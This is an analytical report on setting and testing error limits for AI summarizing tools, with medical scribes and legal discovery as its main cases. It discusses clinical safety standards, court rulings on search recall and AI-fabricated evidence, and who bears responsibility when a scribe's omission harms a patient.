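A single fault can also harm many people at once. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, describes how QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, misread medical codes. Clinicians had to review seven years' worth of incorrectly scored patients. An AI scribe that mis-transcribes a drug's name can likewise repeat the mistake in every clinic that uses it, while a doctor who misunderstands the name puts only their own patients at risk.

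### Allowing for human error

The formula so far compares an AI summary with a perfect one. But the doctor's own note would also have contained errors, and the hospital should hold the scribe responsible only for the difference. Let h be the chance that a note written by a person contains a consequential error that nobody catches. The scribe's additional harm is then (p × (1 − d) − h) × L, and the limit becomes

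p ≤ ((B − C) / L + h) / (1 − d).

If one human note in 2,000 contains such an error, h is 0.05%. The limit in the example then rises from 1% to 1.5% with good review and from 0.2% to 0.3% with weaker review.

Comparing AI notes with human notes is fair only if the same people judge both by the same standard, since changing the standard can raise the share of notes counted as having errors from about a quarter to nearly all. The comparison also assumes that the average human error does as much damage as the average AI error, which is doubtful if AI errors recur across many clinics.

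The alternative to an AI summary is sometimes to read the source document. Before the Home Office had its tool, officials read the full transcript of the asylum interview, so h in that case is the chance that an official doing so overlooks something important. That chance could be higher or lower than a human summarizer's error rate.

### What a test can prove

Once a deployer has a limit, it needs to know whether a product meets it. Suppose a scribe passes n tests without a single consequential error. If its true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

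upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large n, the limit is about 3/n.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ontario's tests used two recordings, far too few to show that a scribe is reliable. A scribe that failed in three consultations out of four could still have produced two perfect notes. Failures are more informative in so small a test. A scribe that failed less than 22% of the time would fail both tests less than 5% of the time, so the six products that missed mental-health details twice probably did so often, at least in conversations like those two.

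If a scribe makes one consequential error in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its rate of such errors is about 0.16%, rather than the 0.1% it would be with none. To get back to 0.1%, the deployer would need more than 4,700 tests in total, with no further consequential errors.

These figures also assume that whoever marks the tests notices every error. If the markers catch only half, a clean result in 3,000 tests supports a limit of about 0.2%. The tests must also resemble the deployer's own work. Results from 3,000 quiet consultations between actors with standard accents are weak evidence about error rates in an emergency department on a Saturday night, and results from last year's model may not apply to this year's.

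Reading 3,000 transcripts at six minutes each takes 300 hours. A large hospital could manage that, but a GP practice couldn't, so it makes sense to share the work. Canada's later national scribe programme shared some of it. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that a national advisory group set common requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations, so the provinces did not all have to repeat the same evaluation.

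### Objections to the calculation

At the limit the basic formula allows, the expected harm equals the saving, but the two fall on different people. For each note, the hospital gains £2 and its patients together lose £2 on average. *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) similarly contrasts promoters' claims that scribes reduce burnout among providers with the significant risks that the systems introduce.

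Patients share in the benefit to some extent. In an evaluation of the Canadian programme, about three quarters of clinicians reported saving time. Roughly a fifth of those used the time to see or take on more patients, and about half did other administrative or clinical work. But an earlier appointment for one patient doesn't help another whose allergy was left out of the summary. Patients also can't always opt out of the risk. One participant in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked not to have an AI scribe.

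A deployer can instead leave its own saving out of the limit and require that patients be no worse off than before. The condition becomes p × (1 − d) ≤ h. With h at 0.05%, this allows an error rate of 0.5% if reviewers catch 90% of errors and 0.1% if they catch half. The hospital still has to save money for the project to make sense, but it cannot do so by increasing harm to patients. This rule is better wherever the people at risk have no say in the decision.

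Some losses are also hard to price. Courts put sums on injuries, and health economists put values on years of life, so a hospital can at least defend a figure for L. It is much harder to put a figure on sending a refugee back to a country that imprisons them, or on removing a child from its parents because a summary included a statement nobody made. Whatever figure a ministry chose, a large enough saving in officials' time would outweigh it.

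Fixed floors deal with this better than a higher price would. A fixed floor is a minimum standard that no saving can offset, such as a pass mark for accuracy in Ontario's scoring. It can be a very low maximum error rate or a rule about how people use the summary. For example, a hospital could forbid anyone from changing an allergy field based on an AI summary alone. Requiring zero errors wouldn't be sensible, because people make errors too and no finite number of tests could prove that a product makes none.

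NHS risk ratings contain something like a floor. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a standard for exchanging health data, rates each hazard from 1 to 5 according to how likely it is and how much harm it could do:

| Harm | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
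| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

One death counts as major and several deaths as catastrophic. A rating of 5 is unacceptable, and a 4 requires the organisation to eliminate or control the hazard. The organisation may accept a 3 only when further reduction is impractical. Cost can justify leaving a hazard alone only at a rating of 2 or below, so it can never justify leaving a catastrophic hazard alone, because those rate at least 3 however unlikely they are.

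The weak point of this matrix is that it defines likelihood in words. "Very low" means a negligible or nearly negligible possibility, but the rating depends heavily on what the organisation is counting. Suppose a scribe makes a potentially fatal allergy error in one note in 100,000. For a single note, that looks like a very low likelihood of one death, with a rating of 2. A health service that files 500,000 notes a year would have about five such errors, so the likelihood of at least one is very high and the rating becomes 5. A deployer should therefore rate the hazard over a year of its own use.

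A third difficulty is that most of the inputs are guesses. Hospitals can measure B − C fairly well, and they can estimate p by auditing drafts and d by planting errors, but L will remain uncertain. A deployer can still use the formula to calculate how large L can get before the tool stops saving money. If 5% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as physicians judged in the Davis pilot, and reviewers catch half of them, a net saving of £2 a note covers an average loss of no more than 2 / (0.05 × 0.5), or £80. A hospital can judge whether an undetected error of that kind costs more than £80 on average without knowing L precisely.

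If plausible inputs give some limits above the measured error rate and some below it, the calculation doesn't show whether that rate is acceptable, and the deployer should start with uses where L is clearly small. A deployer who refuses to make the estimates still assumes values implicitly. Supply Ontario, for example, put a value on accuracy by giving it 20 points, without considering the consequences of an error.

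### Separate limits for errors and for groups

A single average hides the differences between errors. A deployer can instead divide the permitted harm among several kinds, so that the total of pᵢ × (1 − dᵢ) × Lᵢ over every kind i stays within B − C. With the £2 from the earlier example, an invented set of limits might look like this:

| Kind of error | Average loss if missed | Share caught | Limit on drafts | Expected harm per note |
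|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergy | £10,000 | 50% | 0.01% | £0.50 |
| Missing symptom | £1,000 | 30% | 0.1% | £0.70 |
| Wrong follow-up date | £40 | 80% | 5% | £0.40 |

The total is £1.60, which leaves 40p for errors nobody thought to list. The hospital can tolerate 500 times as many wrong dates as wrong allergies. If it sets a limit for omissions, it also has to look for them. Lawyers do something similar when they search large collections of documents and set targets for the share of relevant documents they must find.

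To check a limit of 0.01%, the hospital would need about 30,000 tests without an error if it sampled its notes at random. It would need fewer if it tested only consultations in which allergies come up. If allergies come up in one consultation in 20, and the errors occur only there, the limit within those consultations is 0.2%, and about 1,500 tests without an error are enough.

Averages also hide differences between patients. Suppose a scribe makes consequential errors in 0.5% of notes for nine tenths of a hospital's patients and in 5% for the remaining tenth, whose accents it handles badly. The overall rate is 0.95%, so the scribe meets a 1% limit even though the error rate for one group is five times that limit. NHS England warns of the same problem for people with speech disorders. Many of the affected patients belong to groups that equality law protects, such as ethnic minorities and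 disabled people.

The hospital can fix this by applying the limit to each group separately and running enough tests for each. A random sample of 300 notes would include only about 30 from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 30 notes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. The hospital would need about 300 notes from that group. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. It has since agreed to require test results in future purchases.

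Separate testing is difficult for very small groups. A hospital may never see 300 patients with a particular speech disorder, and then it can't show that the scribe is safe for them. It can still offer them a note written by a person, or have someone compare every draft with the recording.

### The NHS clinical safety standards

The Auditor General of Ontario cited NHS England's rule that AI scribes must be registered as Class I medical devices as an example of better practice. The MHRA's July 2026 decision removed the basis for that rule. England's clinical safety standards are a more durable model, because they apply to digital products in the NHS whether or not they are medical devices.

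The clinical safety standard DCB0129 covers companies that make health software, and its counterpart DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, to identify hazards and record them in a hazard log with the measures that reduce them. A safety case sets out the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every deployer has to write its own, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed the same product. This division suits AI summaries because the provider knows the software and the deployer knows who will read the summaries.

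The NHS advises organisations not to adopt technology that fails the standards, but many have adopted tools without evidence that they pass. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the digital tools the organisations supplied data on, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Nobody can therefore assume that a hospital has assessed a tool just because it uses it. However, a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, and the figures cover every kind of health software, not just scribes.

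The current versions of the standards also date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address the new risks of AI and ambient voice technology. Focus groups for the review found existing compliance mechanisms insufficient, and wanted tighter requirements for high-risk uses and more flexibility elsewhere. For now, health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, but future versions are likely to carry a stronger duty to comply. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, consultation on the changes closed on 11 September 2026.

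### A procedure for deployers

A deployer can get most of the steps it needs from the standards and NHS England's guidance on scribes, and the numbers from the calculations above. Suppose a hospital wants an AI scribe to draft the letters its diabetes clinic sends to GPs.

1. *Trace later uses.* The clinic's doctor is only the first reader. A GP will change a prescription because of the letter, a community nurse may give insulin according to it, and another program may later summarize it. The hospital should ask each of these readers what they rely on and whether they see any other account of the appointment. If the nurse sees nothing else, review at the clinic is the last reliable chance to catch an error.

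2. *Name the worst error.* Here it is probably a wrong insulin dose, or a letter that leaves out a change of dose. The clinical safety officer enters both in the hazard log and rates them over a year of letters. NHS England's guidance adds a less obvious hazard, in which the software mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis.

3. *Set limits.* The hospital writes them down before it sees any results, so that a disappointing test can't persuade it to relax them. It might allow a wrong or missing dose in at most one draft in 1,000 and accept many more errors in the wording of dietary advice. It could add a fixed floor: no letter leaves until someone has compared the dose with the prescription.

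4. *Test.* NHS England expects suppliers to provide evidence of their error and omission rates, but its list of suppliers is self-certified and it makes only preliminary completeness checks. The hospital therefore needs results of its own. NHS England limits pilots to four months, and a clinic that sends 200 letters a week would produce about 3,400 in that time. If they all mention insulin and the first 3,000 contain no dose errors, the clinic has just enough evidence for its limit. Comparing one dose with one prescription might take half a minute, so 3,000 comparisons would take 25 hours, compared with 300 hours to read all the transcripts. The hospital still needs a smaller full comparison to find errors it did not expect, and separate tests for patients whose speech the scribe may handle badly.

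5. *Monitor.* The hospital should compare the performance it observes in its own data with what the supplier reports, as the guidance advises. Suppose the hospital checks 100 random letters a month against the recordings. If an update raises the rate of consequential errors to 5%, the sample will almost certainly include one within a month. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 63%, so a clean month is weak reassurance. The hospital should decide in advance what result will make it stop using the scribe, and who has the authority to switch it off.

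6. *Reclassify when the use changes.* An update can add functions, and staff can find new uses for old ones. If the supplier starts to market the scribe as a way to choose insulin doses, its new purpose makes it a medical device under the rules that NHS England and the MHRA restated in their joint letter. A change in the clinic's own habits can matter just as much. In the basic example, a hospital whose reviewers caught 90% of errors could accept an error rate of 1%. If its doctors stop reading the drafts, it saves the £1 that checking cost, but d falls to zero and the limit drops to 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%.

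## How legal discovery measures what it misses

Lawyers were setting error tolerances long before generative AI. In the stage of an American lawsuit called discovery, each side has to search its own files and hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, including those that hurt its case. A large case may involve millions of documents, and judges expect a reasonable search rather than one that finds every relevant document. Some also expect the searching side to estimate how much it missed.

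Law firms use AI for two jobs in discovery. Sorting software decides, or helps a lawyer decide, whether each document is relevant. Summarizing software condenses documents, case files or depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony taken before trial. Lawyers have good methods for measuring sorting errors, but there is very little published evidence on errors in AI summaries.

### Why a search need not be perfect

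The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* includes Rule 26, the main federal rule on discovery, which limits discovery to relevant material that is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit. A lawyer must sign each response to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that it complies with the rules. A party that later learns its response was materially incomplete must correct it.

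The duty is therefore to search reasonably. *Commentary on Defense of Process*, published by the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, makes this its first principle and explains that the process need not be perfect, or even the best available. A New York federal court had already ruled in 2006 that nobody was obliged "to examine every scrap of paper".

For years, hardly anyone measured what these searches missed. Bauer (2018) recounts that courts assumed lawyers reading documents one by one were accurate, and deferred to their judgement unless the other side could show a deficiency. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack reported that two software methods were more effective than exhaustive human review. A federal judge approved the use of such software the following year, and other courts then did the same. One court later ruled that it was wrong to hold software to a higher standard than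 keyword searches or human readers.

Lawyers call these methods technology-assisted review. In one common version, they first label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance, lawyers read the ones at the top, and the software uses their decisions to rank the rest again. They stop when further reading would find too few relevant documents to justify the cost. With generative AI, lawyers can instead describe the case in a prompt and have the model classify each document as relevant or irrelevant.

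### Recall and the elusion test

Two ratios describe how much a search missed:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents

elusion = relevant documents in the discarded pile ÷ all documents in the discarded pile

Nobody knows the total number of relevant documents, because nobody has read every discarded document. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones were discarded.

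Suppose a company finds 80,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. Its lawyers read 3,000 of the discarded documents and find that 15 are relevant. Elusion is 15 ÷ 3,000, or 0.5%, so the company has probably missed about 900,000 × 0.005 = 4,500 relevant documents. Its recall is

80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 4,500) ≈ 95%.

Because this is a sample, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,500 to 7,400, which puts recall between 91% and 97%. If the lawyers had read only 385 documents and found two relevant ones, the elusion estimate would still be about 0.5%, but recall could be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

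Lawyers therefore argue about sample sizes. The law firm Sidley describes a 2024 dispute in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in which the plaintiffs wanted a 98% confidence level with a margin of error of two percentage points, and the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five. The usual formula gives a sample of about 3,400 documents for the plaintiffs' terms and about 385 for the defendants'.

The two sides also disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion. The choice matters because a search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. If the company in the example had found only 4,500 relevant documents and missed another 4,500, elusion would still be 0.5%, but recall would be 50%.

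Recall can mislead too, if lawyers calculate it for only part of the process. Companies often use search terms to narrow a collection before running the sorting software. If the search terms had excluded 20,000 relevant documents, the company's true recall would be 80,000 ÷ 104,500, or 77%. In a price-fixing case about chemicals called diisocyanates, the defendants proposed to leave such documents out of the calculation. The court's special master, an expert who supervised discovery, called this "plainly unreasonable", according to The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023).

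The result also depends on the people who read the sample. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of bias when reviewers know that every document they read has already been judged irrelevant. If the reviewers in the example recognized only half of the relevant documents in the sample, the company would have missed about 9,000, and its recall would be 90%.

### How much courts let parties miss

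American courts have often accepted recall of around 75% to 85%. In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (Mitchell, 2020), a former chief executive sued an aviation company over about $50 million. His search terms produced 322,000 documents, of which 3.3% were relevant. The two sides had not agreed on a recall target beforehand. The company planned to stop at 65%, Lawson wanted 75% to 85%, and they argued for weeks before the company agreed to 80%. It eventually reached 85%.

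Lawson then asked for about 800 more documents that contract lawyers had provisionally marked as relevant. Judge Angel Mitchell refused. She had found no case in which a court required 100% recall, she thought the documents would add little or nothing to those Lawson already had, and Lawson refused to pay for them. The cost of producing them was also part of her reasoning, but it mattered less. The company had spent about $600,000 to produce 9,128 relevant documents, or $66 each, and the remaining 800 would have cost roughly $40 to $50 each.

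Reaching these percentages does not guarantee that a search will be accepted as adequate. Recall in the diisocyanates case ranged from 74% to 89%, within or above the 70% to 80% that the parties had described as generally acceptable. The special master still told some defendants to keep reviewing documents, because 15% and 19% of the last ones they had reviewed were relevant. A guide for federal judges likewise warns that 80% may suit one case without being a benchmark for others.

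Parties now commonly sample the discarded pile. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the court required this after an ordinary keyword search and ordered the company to hand over any relevant documents found in the sample. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) reports that a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled on 19 August 2026 that parties must confirm that their rate of missed documents "falls within acceptable limits". The court refused to make the defendants check for irrelevant documents among those they planned to hand over, because the rules do not forbid handing over too much.

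The law is less settled on whether the other side may see the results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to make the final decision on each document. It disclosed this and said that people were checking samples of the tool's decisions. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates. The court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026). That puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because those estimates are some of the best evidence of a deficiency.

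Within days, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the documents that Uber's reviewers had marked as irrelevant while training its sorting software. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that courts have long been split on such disclosure. Whether a court orders it depends largely on what the parties agreed at the start.

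### Privileged documents sent by mistake

Discovery also has rules for a more damaging error, in which one side accidentally hands over confidential communications with its lawyers. Under Rule 26, the sender can notify the recipient, who must promptly return, set aside or destroy the documents and may not use them until the court has decided whether they are privileged.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), the sender keeps its right to confidentiality, which lawyers call privilege, only if the disclosure was accidental, it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the mistake, and it acted promptly to correct it.

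Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* describes an investment firm that gave prosecutors more than 22,000 documents, over 5,400 of them privileged. The firm's lawyers had told a contractor to treat any document containing certain names as not privileged, and one of the firm's own lawyers was on the list. When the firm discovered the mistake about a year later, it demanded the documents back within 24 hours. In August 2026 a judge ruled that it had lost privilege over all of them, mainly because the instruction was faulty and nobody had checked a reasonably large sample first. The firm had faced no deadline, which made the failure to check harder to excuse.

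A hospital that corrects a wrong AI summary as soon as someone complains is in a similar position. The prompt correction matters, but it doesn't make up for skipping a check that would have exposed the fault.

### Where the method fails for summaries

A discovery-style recall target would be a poor safeguard for AI summaries because recall gives every document the same weight. If one of the 4,500 missed documents in the example is an engineer's email warning that a product will kill someone, finding it would raise recall by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

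The special master in the diisocyanates case said that recall alone was of limited use for judging a search for rare documents. He also looked at what the missed documents contained, and generally found that they resembled ones the defendants had already produced. Judge Mitchell observed that Lawson did not need an elusive "smoking gun" to prove his claims. Both tolerated missed documents partly because large companies record the same thing many times. But a patient may mention an allergy only once, and a witness may correct an earlier answer in a single line of a long deposition.

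Sorting also leaves rejected documents intact, so a lawyer can take a random sample of them. A summary produces no similar set of omissions to sample. It may drop half a sentence, a date or the word "alleged", so someone has to define a single omission before counting them. They also have to know what the reader needs, as with the Northfield water report.

False positives in document searches and summaries also differ. An irrelevant document that gets through sorting is real, and the person who opens it can see that it doesn't matter, but a fabrication in a summary is evidence that does not exist. Courts can therefore concentrate on what a document search missed, while anyone testing summaries has to check for additions too.

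### Tests on legal material

Few tests of AI summaries of legal material have been published, and the two described here, from 2025 and 2026, do not show how often summaries of written case files are wrong.

*Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) measured errors directly, but in summaries of videos. Of the summaries, 64.2% captured every relevant event, and 55% of the videos produced summaries without fabrications. Reviewers rated 71.7% of the summaries as medium or high quality, so some summaries with those ratings must have contained errors. The study concludes that the tool could not reliably produce accurate summaries, but that a first draft could be useful to someone who knows the facts and can correct it. Following events and sound in a video is harder than reading a transcript, so summaries of text probably contain fewer errors.

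Depositions are closer to the documents that lawyers usually summarize. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a tool to help lawyers check AI summaries of depositions. The paper uses nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. One model writes a summary, and another extracts a list of facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. The tool marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing, and checks whether the summary's citations support its claims.

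In one example, a summary said a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited passage mentioned the $10 million but not life insurance, and the tool marked the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who clicked the link and saw the right number might easily have accepted the claim.

The list of missing facts is the more useful feature, because a reviewer can use it to check for omissions. It resembles the method that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes and has the same weakness. If the model leaves a fact out of the list, the tool cannot report it as missing from the summary. Farzi and colleagues present a prototype but do not report how many errors it catches or whether lawyers work better with it. One member of the team works for Nextpoint, a company that supported the research.

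They also cite a 2024 finding that leading legal research tools produced fabrications more than 17% of the time. Those tools were answering questions about the law, so the figure should not be used as an error rate for summaries of evidence.

### When AI misstates the evidence

Most court cases about AI errors involve lawyers citing rulings that AI invented. The Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* reports that in June 2026 a judge removed four lawyers from a case over such errors. But these cases provide little evidence about summaries, because the model was usually supplying law from outside the case rather than condensing a document it had been given.

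In *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, decided in December 2025, the plaintiff filed a declaration of more than 40 pages to stop the court from deciding the case without a trial. The declaration quoted sworn testimony that the witnesses had never given, with citations to the transcripts. Judge Carlton Reeves wrote that someone had apparently used AI "not to hallucinate the law, but to hallucinate the facts" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations*, 2026).

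The plaintiff admitted he had used generative AI to draft at least part of the declaration and had not reviewed it before signing. His lawyer had taken the depositions himself and had copies of the transcripts, but did not catch the invented quotations either. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay the other side $4,000 and take a course on AI errors, and the plaintiff to pay $1,000.

It is less certain that this was a summarizing error. eDiscovery Today infers that the plaintiff used AI to summarize the depositions, but the parts of the ruling it quotes mention only drafting. Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* states that he admitted to using AI for summaries, but this is weak confirmation because it also attributes to the court a phrase about summarizing that appears in eDiscovery Today's own commentary.

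In the other case, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity in July 2025 to "synthesize" the public documents in a lawsuit over a Mississippi law. The court issued the resulting draft as a temporary restraining order, which can block an action while a court considers the case. The defendants pointed out that the order named the wrong parties, contained allegations that were not in the complaint and relied on statements by four people whose declarations were not in the case record, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

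The court replaced the order three days after issuing it. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight," explaining that someone had posted an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. He said the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome. His letter does not establish which errors came from Perplexity. Still, the tool was used to condense case documents, and a judge's office issued the result before anyone had properly compared it with them.

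Little harm from AI summaries of evidence has therefore been documented. Both cases involved statements in public filings, where opposing lawyers had a reason to check them. Neither is a clear example of a summary that left out important evidence.

Such omissions would be much harder to discover. Rule 26 ordinarily protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, so the other side usually won't see an internal AI summary. If the summary omits a helpful admission by a witness and the lawyer advises a client to settle for too little, neither may ever find out. As with clinical incident reports, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that these errors are rare.

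### What other deployers could borrow

Deployers outside the law could still adopt three habits from discovery, with some changes.

They could state a target before they start. Without one, the two sides in *Lawson* began to argue about recall after the company had already spent a good deal on the review. For summaries, the target should name the facts that matter as well as a percentage. An asylum office might require that summaries include every threat, arrest and injury the applicant described, and set a looser limit for omitted details of the journey. It could then choose the limits and test sizes the same way as the hospital with its diabetes letters.

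Deployers could also sample what a summary left out. If each statement in the summary links to a passage in the source, the unlinked passages are roughly the model's discarded pile. Suppose an asylum office draws 500 of these passages at random from many interviews, and reviewers find that five of them, or 1%, contain something the official needed and the summary did not include. If a typical interview has 60 unlinked passages, the summaries omit about 0.6 important facts per interview, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 1.4.

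The reviewers should also receive some passages that the summary used, without being told which are which, to reduce the bias that ACEDS describes. The office would still need to check linked passages separately, because a summary can cite the right page and leave out half of its content. This method would have been difficult to use in the Home Office's pilot, because the summaries had no references to the transcript.

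The last habit is disclosure to the other side. In *Pauliah*, the defence lawyers could search the transcripts for the declaration's quotations because they had both documents. An asylum applicant, a patient or a parent in a child protection case likewise needs both the summary and its source, early enough to correct a mistake before the decision. Deployers should also publish their error estimates without waiting for someone to prove a specific deficiency, as the plaintiffs in *Schulte* had to.

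## Who is responsible when the stakes were misjudged

Suppose a woman at a hospital clinic tells the doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The hospital's AI scribe leaves this out of the note, and the doctor signs it. Six months later she comes back with pneumonia, too feverish to answer questions. A second doctor finds no allergy in her record and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. She spends four days in intensive care before she recovers.

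The hospital had regarded the scribe as a clerical tool. It ran a short pilot, asked staff whether they liked the product and never counted its errors. Someone who asks who is responsible for the woman's injury could mean any of four things:

- *Cause.* Whose conduct, had it been different, would have prevented the injury?
- *Duty.* Whose job was it to prevent this kind of error?
- *Blame.* Who did worse than we could fairly expect of them, given what they knew and what they could do?
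- *Compensation.* Who has to pay?

The questions of who caused an injury, who is to blame and who must pay can have different answers. AI software can help cause an injury, but nobody can sensibly blame it. An NHS hospital pays for the negligence of the doctors it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A doctor who signs every note without reading it deserves blame even if no patient is harmed, but in that case owes no compensation.

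Compensation is a fixed sum, so if one party pays more, the others pay less. But one party can deserve more blame without the others deserving less. A doctor who never read the note is just as careless even if the maker of the AI scribe that wrote it turns out to have behaved disgracefully.

### The doctor who signed

The first doctor was the only person who had both heard the patient and seen the note. The managers weren't in the room, and the second doctor had nothing to compare the note with. Later readers also take a signature to mean that somebody has vouched for the text. If signers weren't responsible for what they signed, those readers would have little reason to trust any note.

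Professional rules support this view. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to keep clear and accurate records and makes no exception for notes drafted by software. In the United States, Medicare regulations require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record (Unutzer, *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*). Many professionals accept this responsibility. *AI transcription in social work records* (Browne Jacobson, 2026) reports that social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's research assumed full responsibility for their AI transcription tools.

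The main reply is that after fifteen patients, the doctor may have forgotten the remark about penicillin, and nothing in the note would remind them. A human note-taker who missed a remark would feel comfortable asking about it, the lawyer Jennifer Geetter told Healthcare Dive, whereas the AI scribe resolves the uncertainty without alerting the doctor.

A doctor who never opened the draft clearly deserves more blame, but it is less clear that this failure caused the injury. English courts generally ask whether careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and in clinical negligence cases they do not compensate patients for a lost chance of avoiding it. In the trial by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them found only about half of the omissions. The doctor's lawyer could therefore argue that a careful reader would probably have missed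 the allergy too.

A judge might well reject that argument, since an allergy that makes the throat swell is more memorable than most details in a consultation. But the argument is awkward for anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard. The doctor who skipped the review is liable if it would probably have caught the error, but if it probably wouldn't have, the hospital was relying on a check that did not work.

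### The hospital that chose the scribe

The hospital chose the scribe, decided how many patients each doctor would see and, by never setting an error tolerance, accepted whatever errors the scribe made. Suppose it also allowed one minute to review each note. A 500-word note takes about two minutes just to read. The doctor could run late, finish the notes at home or sign without reading properly. A doctor who signs under those conditions is less to blame than one who had ten minutes and used them for something else, and even less to blame if they had told managers that a minute wasn't enough.

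The hospital also has information that no single doctor has. If the scribe drops an allergy from one note in 1,000, a doctor who writes 4,000 notes a year will sign about four drafts with that fault and may notice one or two, which looks like bad luck. A hospital with 200,000 notes a year has about 200 such drafts, enough for the hospital to find a pattern if it looks for one. The duty to find recurring faults therefore falls more naturally on the hospital than on its doctors.

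A hospital can also easily adopt some remedies that are unavailable to a doctor acting alone. Healthcare Dive's list of precautions includes prompts in the records system to confirm medicines, doses and allergies. A prompt reading "Any allergies mentioned today?" would have taken the first doctor a few seconds to answer and given them a reason to think about something missing from the page.

In its defence, the hospital could say that it did not build the model, relied on the supplier's figures and bought the scribe because its doctors were exhausted. The doctors' own notes would have contained errors too. These points matter most if the hospital made a serious attempt to measure the risk. Suppose it had set a limit of one missing allergy in 10,000 signed notes and had shown that the scribe and its doctors together met it. About 20 such notes a year would still enter its records. It would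 be harsh to blame the managers for one of them. But the hospital would have accepted those errors to save time, and there is a good moral case that it should compensate the patients who are harmed. Under English negligence law, those patients generally have no right to compensation unless somebody was at fault.

### The company that made the scribe

A provider controls the design, writes the claims that buyers rely on, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. It may also be the first to learn of the fault, because it receives complaints from many hospitals.

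Suppose the company had received 30 reports that the scribe left out allergies when patients mentioned them on their way out of the room, and had planned a fix for the next release but told nobody. The company would deserve a great deal of blame, since it could have told hospitals what to check in one email. A doctor who read the note carefully but did not think about allergies would deserve less, having had no reason to expect that error. The company's silence would not excuse a doctor who never opened the note, because a warning would not have helped someone who wasn't reading.

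A provider that relies on human review to help keep its product safe also has to consider how well people can do that review. The company might reply that it sold a drafting tool and told every customer to review the drafts. That is a reasonable answer to an occasional misheard word, but a poor one to a fault that the company knew about and that reviewers are likely to miss.

The regulator's classification has a limited effect on who is responsible. Suppose that, like the MHRA, it had classed scribes that only summarize as administrative tools. That would not mean it had found their omissions harmless. A small practice with no means of testing software could more reasonably rely on the classification than a large hospital that had received the accompanying advice on monitoring. The regulator itself would deserve criticism if it had ignored good evidence of serious harm, though English courts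 rarely make regulators pay damages for careless decisions of this kind.

### Shared responsibility and its main danger

Most plausibly, all three parties share responsibility, because each could have prevented the injury in a different way. The second doctor may share it too. In the original case the patient was too ill to answer questions, but if she had been able to talk, a doctor who prescribed penicillin without asking her about allergies would have skipped an ordinary precaution.

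If several parties are liable in England for the same injury, the patient can usually recover the full amount from any one of them without having to work out each party's share. The party that pays can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a court awards £100,000 and considers the hospital 60% responsible and the company 40%. The patient can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which then has to pursue the company for £40,000.

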